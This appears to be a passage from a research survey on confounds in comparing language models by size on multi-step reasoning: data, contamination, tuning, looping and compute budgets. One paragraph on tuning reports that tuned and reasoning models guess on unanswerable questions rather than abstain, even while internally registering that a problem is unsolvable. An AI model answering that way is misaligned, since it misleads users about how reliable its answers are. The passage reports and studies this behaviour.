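More training text can make up for a large difference in model size. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B. The two models took similar amounts of computation to train, so the smaller one must have seen several times as much text, which was also newer. To check whether the amount of text biases a comparison by size, a researcher can add the logarithm of the token count and its product with the number of steps to the regression. But if token counts rise with size throughout a model family, the regression can't separate their effects, and the researcher needs a suite of models that varies the two independently.

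The mix of training text also matters, because mathematics and code contain many worked chains of steps, and a larger share of them should help most on long problems. The size-by-complexity interaction will look too big if the larger models in a sample were trained on more of this material, and too small if the smaller models were. Inkling-Small's later recipe may have hidden some of Inkling's advantage in this way. Comparing sizes within a family avoids the problem if the developer used the same mix for every size, which outsiders often can't confirm. A stronger check is to train several sizes on each of several mixes, as DataDecide does for models of up to 1B parameters, and see whether δ changes.

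### Leaked test questions

A model that has seen a test question with its solution may reproduce the solution from memory instead of working it out. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test to the pretraining text of models from 34M to 344M parameters. With 10 copies or fewer, the models solved almost no problems, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to near the maximum. Larger models gained more from any given number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to about zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could apply to the changed problems.

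Leaked test problems should therefore exaggerate the gain from model size on the problems they cover. Whether they exaggerate it more on long problems depends on the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a model chooses its tokens. With 316 copies of the test problems in the training text, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. At the higher temperature, leaks help mostly on short problems, which could hide a real tendency for larger models to gain more on long ones. At low temperatures, solution length made almost no difference to the accuracy of heavily contaminated models.

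These models were trained on only 20 tokens of text per parameter, far fewer than most released models. Training on more fresh text weakened the effect of the leaks, and more easily in the larger models, so the bias in favour of larger models may be smaller in practice.

Recent models differ greatly in how many leaked test questions they can reproduce. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which a base model gets five solved examples and a question, then keeps writing after it has answered. The score is the share of other test questions that the model writes out in full, with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80% of GSM8K, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.8%. A study that used GSM8K to test multi-step reasoning would favour ERNIE, regardless of ERNIE's size.

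The same paper recalculates scores with no credit for leaked questions, which cuts ERNIE's GSM8K result from 91% to 17%. That is too harsh an estimate of ability, because the model might have solved many of those questions anyway. ERNIE earned all 17 points on the one-fifth of questions it did not reproduce, so it got about 86% of those right, compared with 92% of the ones it did reproduce. Leaks that the test missed may account for some of the 86%. Newly written questions, or old ones with new numbers, give a fairer comparison.

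Researchers who have the training text can search it for the test questions. *HRM-Text* (2026) measures how much of each question falls within sequences of tokens that also occur in the training text, then tests whether scores differ between questions with low and high overlap. The 0.6B model's scores did not differ significantly. The 1B model's scores differed significantly only on the reading test DROP, and only when a match required 13 tokens in a row rather than 20. With so many tests, that one result could easily be due to chance.

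### Giving every model the same practice

A developer can also train a model on questions that resemble those in a test, or share their format, without using the test's own questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it distorts comparisons when some models have had much more of this training than others. To correct for this, they give every model the same task-specific training before testing it.

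They took 56 base models from 70M to 70B parameters and fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new.

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, and c is the point where accuracy starts to rise above chance. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the lead of newer models over older ones with the same training computation. The team chose that date because developers had begun to report practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining.

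The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same examples and tested them again. The examples were about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for the multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The table shows how far ahead the newer models were.

| Test | Lead before practice | Lead after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
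| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the remaining leads is statistically significant. On ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had a clear lead only when the prompt listed the options and asked the model to pick one. They had almost no lead in the usual version of these tests, where the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Leaked questions would probably have helped in both versions, so familiarity with the format is a better explanation for the original leads.

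In a further experiment, only some copies of the older models received practice. Those copies scored 22 points higher on GSM8K than the others, but the difference disappeared after both groups had further practice.

Before every model was given the same practice, the newer models' lead was 12 points larger on GSM8K, which takes several steps, than on MMLU, which relies more on knowledge. If the large models in a study are mostly newer than the small ones, the study could therefore find that the large models' lead is about 12 points larger on multi-step tasks, even if model size has no effect. If the small models are newer, the study could miss a real increase in the large models' lead on those tasks. Researchers can check for this by giving every model the same practice, comparing only models from the same period, or adding release date and its product with the number of steps to the regression.

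Practice also lowered the amount of training computation at which abilities seemed to emerge. Without it, the older models stayed near chance on MMLU up to about 10²² training operations, the amount used to train Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they rose above chance from about 6 × 10²⁰, the amount used to train Pythia 410M. A straight line against the logarithm of training computation explained 63% of the variation in scores before practice and 95% after. GSM8K showed a similar shift. Lack of practice can therefore hide gains among small models and make it seem that only large models can do a task. On MMLU, lack of practice explains more of the apparent jump in ability than the choice of scoring scale does, because the jump remained under the Brier score.

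The adjustment has a drawback for studies of reasoning, because practice on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems teaches a model mathematics as well as a format. The adjusted scores therefore measure how well a model can learn the task rather than how well it could already do it. Accuracy still rose steadily with training computation after practice, so the results do not suggest that scale is unimportant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not sort the GSM8K problems by number of steps, so we can't tell how much equal practice would change δ.

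### Varying size with the data held fixed

Training every size on the same text rules out most of these problems. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues trained models of 4 to 24 layers on 250 billion tokens from one text collection. The 24-layer model has about 1 billion parameters, and its layers contain six times as many parameters as those of the 4-layer model. The "reasoning primitives" in the table are small puzzles, such as finding d when a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b.

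| Test | 4 layers | 24 layers | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled from memory | 1.8% | 11.2% | 9 | 1.9 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 13.8% | 33.9% | 20 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics word problems | 9.7% | 29.3% | 20 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning primitives | 19.4% | 47.5% | 28 | 1.3 |

The larger model gained most on reasoning and least on recalled facts when measured in percentage points, but most on facts when measured in log-odds. Although the log-odds figures are rough because each row averages four to six tasks, they show that the ranking of task types by gain can depend on the scale, even when the training data is identical.

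Wang and colleagues controlled the data more tightly by training models on knowledge graphs instead of ordinary text. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each linking two entities by a relation, such as (DC, is the capital of, USA). A program generated the graphs from hidden rules with two to four steps. A rule could be, for example, that if A neighbours B and B is located in C, then A is located in C. Entities and relations had random numbers as names, so the names gave no clues.

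The models had between 0.3M and 1.3B parameters. Each trained on part of a graph and then had to complete 1,000 facts it had not seen, choosing from ten options without writing any reasoning steps. Every missing fact followed from facts in the training data.

With long training, loss on training facts kept falling as models grew, but loss on unseen facts fell and then rose, so the largest models were not the best. The best size was larger for graphs with more facts, entities or relations, but the number of rules hardly affected it.

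The likely reason is overfitting. A model that is too small can't represent the graph, but one with more parameters than it needs can memorise each training fact separately and rely less on the rules. Heavy repetition encourages this, and a typical run of 10,000 training steps with 1,024 facts each makes about 100 passes through a graph of 100,000 facts. Larger models could still match the best result if training stopped early enough, so size did harm only when combined with prolonged training on limited data.

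To predict the best size for a given graph, Wang and colleagues defined its graph search entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a random walk along its links:

H(G) = N_e × (log λ + H_r).

N_e is the number of entities, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are linked. The term log λ is the uncertainty about which entity comes next, and H_r is the uncertainty about which relation leads there. The best model size rose by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of entropy (R² = 0.85). The formula's estimate was also close to the best size for FB15K-237, a real graph of 310,116 facts.

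This works out at 0.008 bits per parameter, about 1/250 of the usual estimate of two bits for stored facts. However, the first figure describes how hard a graph is to search, while the second describes how much information is memorised.

The numbers probably do not carry over to natural text. When Wang and colleagues rewrote the facts in FB15K-237 as English sentences, the curves became noisier, but the largest model was still not always the best. Real names also carry meaning, which should reduce the number of parameters needed. Ordinary pretraining repeats its text far less, so overfitting is less likely, and the team warns against applying the results directly. Their experiment shows that reasoning can stop improving with model size when the data stay fixed. It does not show whether this happens sooner on longer chains, because they did not compare two-step rules with four-step ones.

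### More layers without more parameters

A larger model's extra layers may help with different things than its extra parameters do. A looped transformer separates the two by running the same block of layers several times. Running four layers six times performs as many operations in sequence as running 24 separate layers, with a sixth of the layer parameters.

On simple tasks, running one layer repeatedly can work almost as well as adding more layers. Saunshi and colleagues trained small networks to add three-digit numbers without writing out any steps. With 32 numbers to add, a single layer got no sums right. A single layer run 12 times got 99.6% right, and 12 separate layers got 100%.

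They then trained looped language models on the same 250 billion tokens as the ordinary ones. For each test they calculated how much of the gap between a shallow model and the 24-layer model looping closed:

share closed = (looped − shallow) / (24-layer − shallow).

| Looped model | Recalled facts | Supplied text | Word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, 2 passes | 37% | 56% | 282% | 131% |
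| 8 layers, 3 passes | 44% | 72% | 92% | 153% |
| 6 layers, 4 passes | 58% | 64% | 104% | 136% |
| 4 layers, 6 passes | 52% | 61% | 77% | 133% |

Looping closed more of the gap on reasoning than on facts in every row, which suggests that reasoning depends more on depth, and knowledge of facts more on the number of parameters. The 282% is so high partly because the ordinary 12-layer model was only 2.6 points behind the 24-layer one.

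Saunshi and colleagues found an exception to this pattern when they looped only the middle layers of a 12-layer model. This closed 94% of the gap on fact recall and 62% of the gap on word problems. Extra passes can therefore help a model answer factual questions too, perhaps by making stored facts easier to retrieve.

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured how much networks of 1M to 40M parameters could memorize by training them on invented biographies. The networks stored about two bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. Looping did help with nested arithmetic, which the networks had to answer without written steps. On expressions with 24 operations, a network with two layers scored 7.5%, one that ran two layers six times scored 78%, and one with 12 separate layers scored 35%. The looped network may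 have done better than the 12-layer one because it could learn a procedure once and reuse it, instead of learning it again in several layers.

Later work mostly agrees. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) finds that looping mainly helps with mathematics, and that adding a separate store of learned memories helps recover performance on common-sense questions. *LoopFormer* (2026) reports that looped models predict ordinary text less well than unlooped models with the same computation, but come close to them on reasoning tests. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) cites a finding by Kohli and colleagues that the number of passes needed for a correct answer rises in steps as chains get longer.

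Comparisons with released models are harder to interpret. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.4B looped model called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. After reasoning training, it scored 71.6% on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult science and mathematics problems, compared with 56.4% for Qwen3-1.7B and 73.2% for Qwen3-4B. But Ouro's training data differ from Qwen3's, and its four passes use about four times as much computation per token as a single pass. Looping may therefore explain only part of Ouro's lead over Qwen3-1.7B.

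Depth and parameter count usually grow together within a model family, so a larger model's advantage on multi-step problems may come from its extra layers.

### When data limit what size can achieve

Adding parameters may not help much if the training text contains too little of what a task requires. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) tested 14 open models on proverbs in Arabic, Amharic and Japanese. Each question describes an everyday situation and asks which of four proverbs fits it. The paper's English scores come from an older test with five options, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

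| Model | English | Arabic | Amharic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 32.0% | 30.0% | 27.8% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.0% | 70.1% | 41.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 57.4% | 44.7% | 29.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 82.0% | 67.4% | 30.7% | 89.0% |
| Aya 8B | 58.5% | 44.4% | 25.1% | 62.0% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 69.0% | 53.5% | 25.4% | 76.0% |

Accuracy rose by 23 points in Arabic and 51 in Japanese from the smallest Qwen model to the largest, but by only 1 point in Amharic, where it stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. Gemma gained 13.5 points in Amharic, too much to attribute to chance with 716 questions, so size did help there, though far less than in the other languages. Haj Ahmed and Grissom conclude that extra parameters help only once a model has a minimum competence in the language.

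With better training, Aya Expanse 8B scored 9 points higher in Arabic than the older 8B Aya model. That is almost as much as the older family gained by going from 8B to 35B (10 points). In Amharic, neither the newer training nor the larger size made any real difference.

Poor questions could also have lowered the Amharic scores, because a language model wrote the situations and the automatic quality check flagged more than a third of the Amharic test questions. Haj Ahmed and Grissom rechecked five models without the flagged questions, and their scores changed by at most 1.3 points. The Japanese test has only 100 questions, but a gain of 51 points is far too large to be noise.

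Enevoldsen and colleagues found the opposite pattern on mathematics word problems, where size helped most in the languages with the least training text. Arithmetic is the same in every language, so a larger model may apply what it learned in English once it can read the question. Proverbs depend more on their language and culture, so less of what a model learned in English transfers to them.

The proverb questions take few steps, so they do not directly test the claim about multi-step reasoning. But a similar limit could apply to long derivations. If a model family's training text contained very few of them, its larger models might do no better on long problems than its smaller ones, and a researcher who tested only that family could wrongly conclude that size doesn't help.

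## How instruction tuning and reasoning training affect comparisons by size

Models of different sizes usually differ in both their pretraining text and their training after pretraining. This later training can change a score more than size does, and the same training can help a large model but harm a small one.

### Why released models rarely differ only in size

Like the Qwen Team, other developers tend to train their largest reasoning models with reinforcement learning and their small ones with distillation. A small model that seldom solves a hard problem gets few rewards to learn from, whereas distillation gives it complete solutions. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) cites two comparisons of these methods. A model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 averaged 71.55 on a set of benchmarks, against 58.45 for a counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning.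 For a 24B model from Mistral, the difference was much smaller, 60.71 against 58.91.

Distillation can also fail. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes an attempt to distil a 32B reasoning model into 1.5B and 3B models. The small models wrote much longer and more sophisticated chains of thought but scored lower on MATH and AIME than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions. DeepSeek later distilled a 1.5B reasoning model that other researchers could build on, so small size alone does not explain the failure.

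One experiment shows how much uneven training can distort a comparison. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train 4B and 8B Qwen3 models on synthetic logic problems from an environment called ScaleLogic, then tested them on eight benchmarks in mathematics and science. The table gives the average scores.

| Size | Before the logic training | After it |
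|---|---|---|
| 4B | 49.39% | 60.05% |
| 8B | 50.93% | 60.53% |

The 8B model leads the 4B by 1.5 points when neither has had the additional training and by 0.5 points when both have. If a developer had given the training only to the 8B, it would lead by 11.1 points, whereas giving it only to the 4B would put the 4B ahead by 9.1.

Differences in training can also make size appear to help most on complex problems. The logic training raised the 4B model's score by 22 points on the AIME 2024 competition but by only 6 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If two 4B models differed only in this training, the trained one would lead by about four times as much on the competition problems as on the science questions. If only the larger model in a comparison had this training, the same pattern could be mistaken for an effect of size.

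### The same questions with short and long answers

Boizard and colleagues removed most of these differences by training every size on the same questions. They used one teacher model, Qwen3-235B, to generate two answers to each question, one with its reasoning mode off and one with it on. They then trained Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B on one set of answers or the other. The answers generated with reasoning off still contained some working, so for mathematics the experiment compares short chains of thought with long ones. In one mathematics example, the answer was 1,417 characters long with reasoning off and 11,225 with it on.

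The training questions came in two collections, 1.3 million on general subjects and 300,000 on mathematics. The main tests were divided into four groups by subject and by whether the model chose an option or wrote its own answer. The open-ended general tests covered reading comprehension and following instructions. The open-ended mathematical tests, which need more steps, were GSM8K, MATH-500 (a sample of MATH) and AIME. The table shows average scores, in per cent, after training on the general collection.

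| Tests | 0.5B, short answers | 14B, short answers | Gain from size | 0.5B, long reasoning | 14B, long reasoning | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, open-ended | 24.9 | 66.1 | 41.2 | 41.3 | 74.2 | 32.9 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | 17.7 | 53.6 | 35.9 | 22.4 | 74.7 | 52.3 |
| General, multiple choice | 49.6 | 82.3 | 32.7 | 43.5 | 90.4 | 46.9 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 28.6 | 76.2 | 47.6 | 29.9 | 90.9 | 61.0 |

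On the open-ended tests, the subject that gains more from size depends on the kind of training. As models get larger, scores on general tasks rise 5 points more than scores on mathematics if the models were trained on short answers, but mathematics scores rise 19 points more if they were trained on long reasoning. In log-odds, the gains are about equal with short answers (1.8 for general tasks and 1.7 for mathematics), but clearly larger for mathematics with long reasoning (2.3, against 1.4 for general tasks). Two researchers who tested the same five sizes could therefore disagree about whether scale helps multi-step problems most if their models were trained differently.

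The reversal does not occur in every comparison. On multiple-choice tests, mathematics gained more from size with either kind of training. After training on the mathematics collection, open-ended mathematics also gained more from size, by 52 points to 39 with short answers and 72 to 61 with long reasoning.

With the general collection, the benefit of long reasoning rose steadily with size only on general multiple-choice questions, from a loss of 6 points at 0.5B to a gain of 8 at 14B. On open-ended mathematics, it rose from 5 points at 0.5B to 20 at 1.5B, then stayed between 15 and 22 at larger sizes. On general open-ended tasks, it peaked at 24 points at 1.5B and fell to 8 at 14B.

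Size mattered more when the training covered only mathematics. With that training, long reasoning made the 0.5B model worse on all four groups of tests, including a 24-point loss on general open-ended tasks. The 14B model lost only 2 points on those tasks, and it gained 15 points on open-ended mathematics, where the 0.5B model lost 5. *Beyond Scaling Law* (2025) also warns that more distillation can improve reasoning while harming performance outside the trained subjects. A comparison of reasoning models can thus exaggerate the effect of size on general tasks if the small model lost abilities during training.

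Training on long reasoning can make up for a large difference in size. A 3B model trained this way scored 55.4% on open-ended mathematics, slightly above the 14B model trained on short answers. But its answers are 5 to 20 times longer, so training and using it take more computation. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7B short-answer model matched a 3B reasoning model with a fifth of the training computation. On open-ended mathematics, a 7B short-answer model matched a 1.5B reasoning model that took 1.6 times as much computation to train.

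Boizard and colleagues conclude that a larger model with short answers is usually the better choice for a given amount of computation. Reasoning models became competitive on open-ended tasks from 7B upwards. The paper is inconsistent about training computation, since it also states that no reasoning model matched a short-answer model trained with the same amount. Small reasoning models use computation inefficiently partly because their wrong answers are longer than their right ones, about twice as long at 0.5B, compared with 1.5 times at 14B. Stopping long answers early reduced accuracy as much as it reduced computation.

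The main findings held with a different teacher and Gemma 3 models of 1B to 12B. The experiment included no reinforcement learning and no student above 14B, so its results may not apply to flagship models.

### How tuning changed correct answers, errors and refusals

Tuning also affects how often a model attempts a question. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), some of whom later built ADeLe, studied this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models that are now old: ten GPT models, from a 350M version of GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten LLaMA models of 7B to 70B, and twelve BLOOM models of 560M to 176B. Six BLOOM sizes and three LLaMA sizes came in exact pairs of one raw and one tuned model.

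The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting text. Zhou and colleagues estimated how often people would expect to fail each one, using features such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. They worded each question in 15 ways and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, wrong and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals and replies that did not address the question.

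Correct answers became more common with size and tuning, and less common with difficulty. Models still made errors on easy questions, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. This does not clearly support the claim that larger models gain most on complex tasks, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size and its tuning also differed. Difficulty also meant different things in different tests. Harder sums had more carries, and therefore more steps, whereas harder geography questions were about obscure cities.

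Tuned models avoided far fewer questions than raw ones and gave many more wrong answers. Larger raw models also gave more wrong answers than smaller ones. Avoidance did not reliably rise with difficulty, so the models seldom avoided questions beyond their ability. The fall in avoidance is less worrying because raw models often avoided a question by producing irrelevant text, and tuning taught them to respond to the question.

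Ordinary accuracy counts an avoided question as a failure, so it doesn't show when a tuned model avoids fewer questions but gets more wrong. Suppose that, of 100 questions, a raw model gets 40 right and 20 wrong and avoids 40, while a tuned one gets 55 right and 40 wrong and avoids 5. Accuracy rises from 40% to 55%, but accuracy on the questions attempted falls from 67% to 58%. If the larger model in a comparison has had more of this tuning, part of its lead may come from guessing more often. Reporting right, wrong and avoided answers separately for each model size and problem length would show how much of the lead comes from guessing.

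In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models such as o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, though hand-picked examples can't show how common the failures are. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured such failures more systematically, using over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, such as word problems with key information removed. Increasing model size from 8B to 405B in the Llama family made almost no difference to how often models declined to answer. Two reasoning models declined 24% less often, on average, than the instruction-tuned models they came from, even in mathematics. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but answer unsolvable ones anyway.

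Models also still make errors on easy items. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on finding words that fit spelling rules. The models missed "data" and "papa", which people find easy, more than 92% of the time. The proprietary models' lead was about the same at all four levels of difficulty. Difficulty for people is still a useful guide to difficulty for models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between human and model accuracy across 160 items.

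In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) took 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam and measured each one's difficulty by the share of candidates who got it wrong. Qwen3-VL models, which can read images, scored 6.5% at both 8B and 32B when they answered directly. The versions with reasoning training scored 52.2% at 8B and 61.7% at 32B. The gain from size was therefore zero without reasoning and 9.5 points with it, although scores as low as 6.5% could hide a difference in ability.

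Park and colleagues conclude that size helps more on the easier problems and reasoning helps more on the harder ones. The two sizes tied without reasoning, so the advantage of size on easier problems must come mainly from the runs with reasoning. On the 23 problems that at least 93% of candidates got wrong, the 32B model solved none without reasoning. With reasoning, the 8B model solved nine and the 32B model solved six, a difference small enough to be chance. Reasoning also led the 32B model to fail 11 easier problems that it had solved without reasoning, about half of the roughly 22 it had solved out of 339.

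These results count against the idea that size matters most on hard problems, but problems that people often get wrong do not always require more steps.

### Whether training can replace size

In the most striking case of a small model matching a much larger one, a 4B model trained on ScaleLogic solved 40% of the problems at depth 28, the same share as Qwen3.5-397B. It was trained only on problems up to depth 14. Each problem gives a set of facts and rules and four possible conclusions, only one of which follows from them.

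The 4B model matches the 397B model on this task, but that does not make the two equal in general, or even in logic. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so a score of 40% becomes 20% after the usual correction for guessing. The 397B model attempted 30 problems at that depth, and pure guessing would produce a score of 40% or more about one time in twenty. Its true ability at that depth could be well above or below the 4B model's.

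The 4B model had also been trained on many such problems, while the 397B model attempted them without this training. A fair test of size would train both. The closest evidence comes from repeating the training with the 8B model, where the larger size helped slightly. For the richest form of logic, doubling the depth multiplied the training needed to reach 90% accuracy by about 6.1 for the 4B model and 5.8 for the 8B. For a simpler logic with only "if" and "and", the figures were about 3.2 and 2.9.

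Training did not remove the limit on depth either. The 4B models trained at the greatest depth did no better than guessing at about three times that depth.

Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. A 4B model trained up to depth 8 rose from 84.6% to 93.4% on another test of logical deduction and from 64.7% to 75.1% on a set of logic puzzles. Transfer depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the same model to imitate correct proofs, it solved 97% of new ScaleLogic problems, but its average on the eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49% to 24%. Reinforcement learning on the same problems instead raised that average to 56%. A small model can therefore score well on a task it was trained on and either improve or get much worse on others.

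So training can outweigh a large difference in size when only the smaller model gets it. When both models get it, the larger model's lead varies. Among the students trained on long reasoning, the 14B led the 3B by 19 points on open-ended mathematics. After the logic training, the 8B led the 4B by only half a point. Qwen3 4B and 8B were almost level before that training, so the second result is weak evidence about larger differences in size.

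### Small reasoning models in mathematics and elsewhere

Small models can now score very well on standard mathematics tests. The best ScaleLogic-trained 4B model solved 91.5% of MATH-500 and 43.8% of AIME 2024, though only 31.3% of AIME 2025. It scored 77.0% on the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro and 48.2% on GPQA-Diamond. The gap is wider on the Korean exam, where the 8B Qwen3-VL model scored 52.2%, compared with 93.2% for GPT-5.1 and 99.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, whose sizes are undisclosed.

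Reasoning training helps less reliably outside mathematics and science. *The Shared Word* (2026) tests models on 200 Dutch word puzzles. Phi-4 Mini Reasoning, with about 4B parameters, solved 10%, and the 14B Phi-4 Reasoning solved 9%. GEITje 7B Ultra, an instruction-tuned model made for Dutch, solved 15%. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human attempts failed to solve. Poor Dutch may explain much of the small reasoning models' low scores, but that still limits where their training is useful.

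*The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) finds that parameter count did not predict accuracy on Japanese riddles, though newer models did better. Models with reasoning training solved 19% of the riddles, and the others solved 9%. Most models scored so low that a benefit from size would have been hard to detect.

### Comparing sizes at equal answer-time computation

A larger model does more arithmetic for every token it writes, so letting two sizes reason at the same length gives the larger one more computation. A rough estimate of the cost of an answer is

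operations = 2 × N × T,

where N is the parameter count (the active count for a mixture-of-experts model) and T is the number of tokens written. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. The estimate leaves out the cost of reading the prompt and of looking back over earlier tokens, which becomes significant in long answers. The formulas that Boizard and colleagues used include both.

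This worked example uses the average answer lengths that Park and colleagues report. The "Instruct" rows are for instruction-tuned models that wrote out their reasoning, and the "Thinking" rows are for versions with reasoning training.

| Qwen3-VL model | Average tokens | Operations per answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 5,450 | 87 trillion | 46.3% |
| 8B Thinking | 8,842 | 141 trillion | 52.2% |
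| 32B Instruct | 3,703 | 237 trillion | 54.6% |
| 32B Thinking | 7,808 | 500 trillion | 61.7% |

The 32B Thinking model leads the 8B by 9.5 points but uses 3.5 times as much computation. To compare them at the 8B's cost, a researcher would set a budget of 141 trillion operations per answer. The 32B model could then write

141 trillion / (2 × 32 billion) ≈ 2,200 tokens,

or less than a third of its usual length. None of the published runs used that length. The closest is the 32B Instruct model, which wrote 3,703 tokens and scored 2.4 points above the 8B Thinking model. With 339 problems, a difference that small could be chance, and the 32B still used 1.7 times as much computation. At equal cost, the two sizes may well be about level on this exam.

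The researcher could instead give the smaller model more compute. With 500 trillion operations, the 8B model could write about 31,000 tokens, enough for three complete answers and a majority vote. If the researcher matched only the average compute, a model could still use more on hard problems than on easy ones, which a strict cap on every answer would not allow.

A token limit can exaggerate a larger model's lead on long problems if smaller models write more than they need to, but a limit on computation can hide that lead. Suppose a 32B model and an 8B model both need 200 tokens per step. With 141 trillion operations, the 32B model can complete 11 steps and the 8B model 44. The larger model would fail every 16-step problem, no matter how reliable its steps were, and its advantage would seem to disappear as problems got longer. With a much higher limit, both models would finish, and the larger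 model's greater accuracy could show in the results.

It is therefore safer to run each model size at several compute budgets and plot accuracy against computation separately for each number of steps. Reasoning ability can be tested by comparing the models at budgets large enough for both to finish. Comparing them at equal computation shows which is more accurate for that amount, and the answer may differ between short and long problems.
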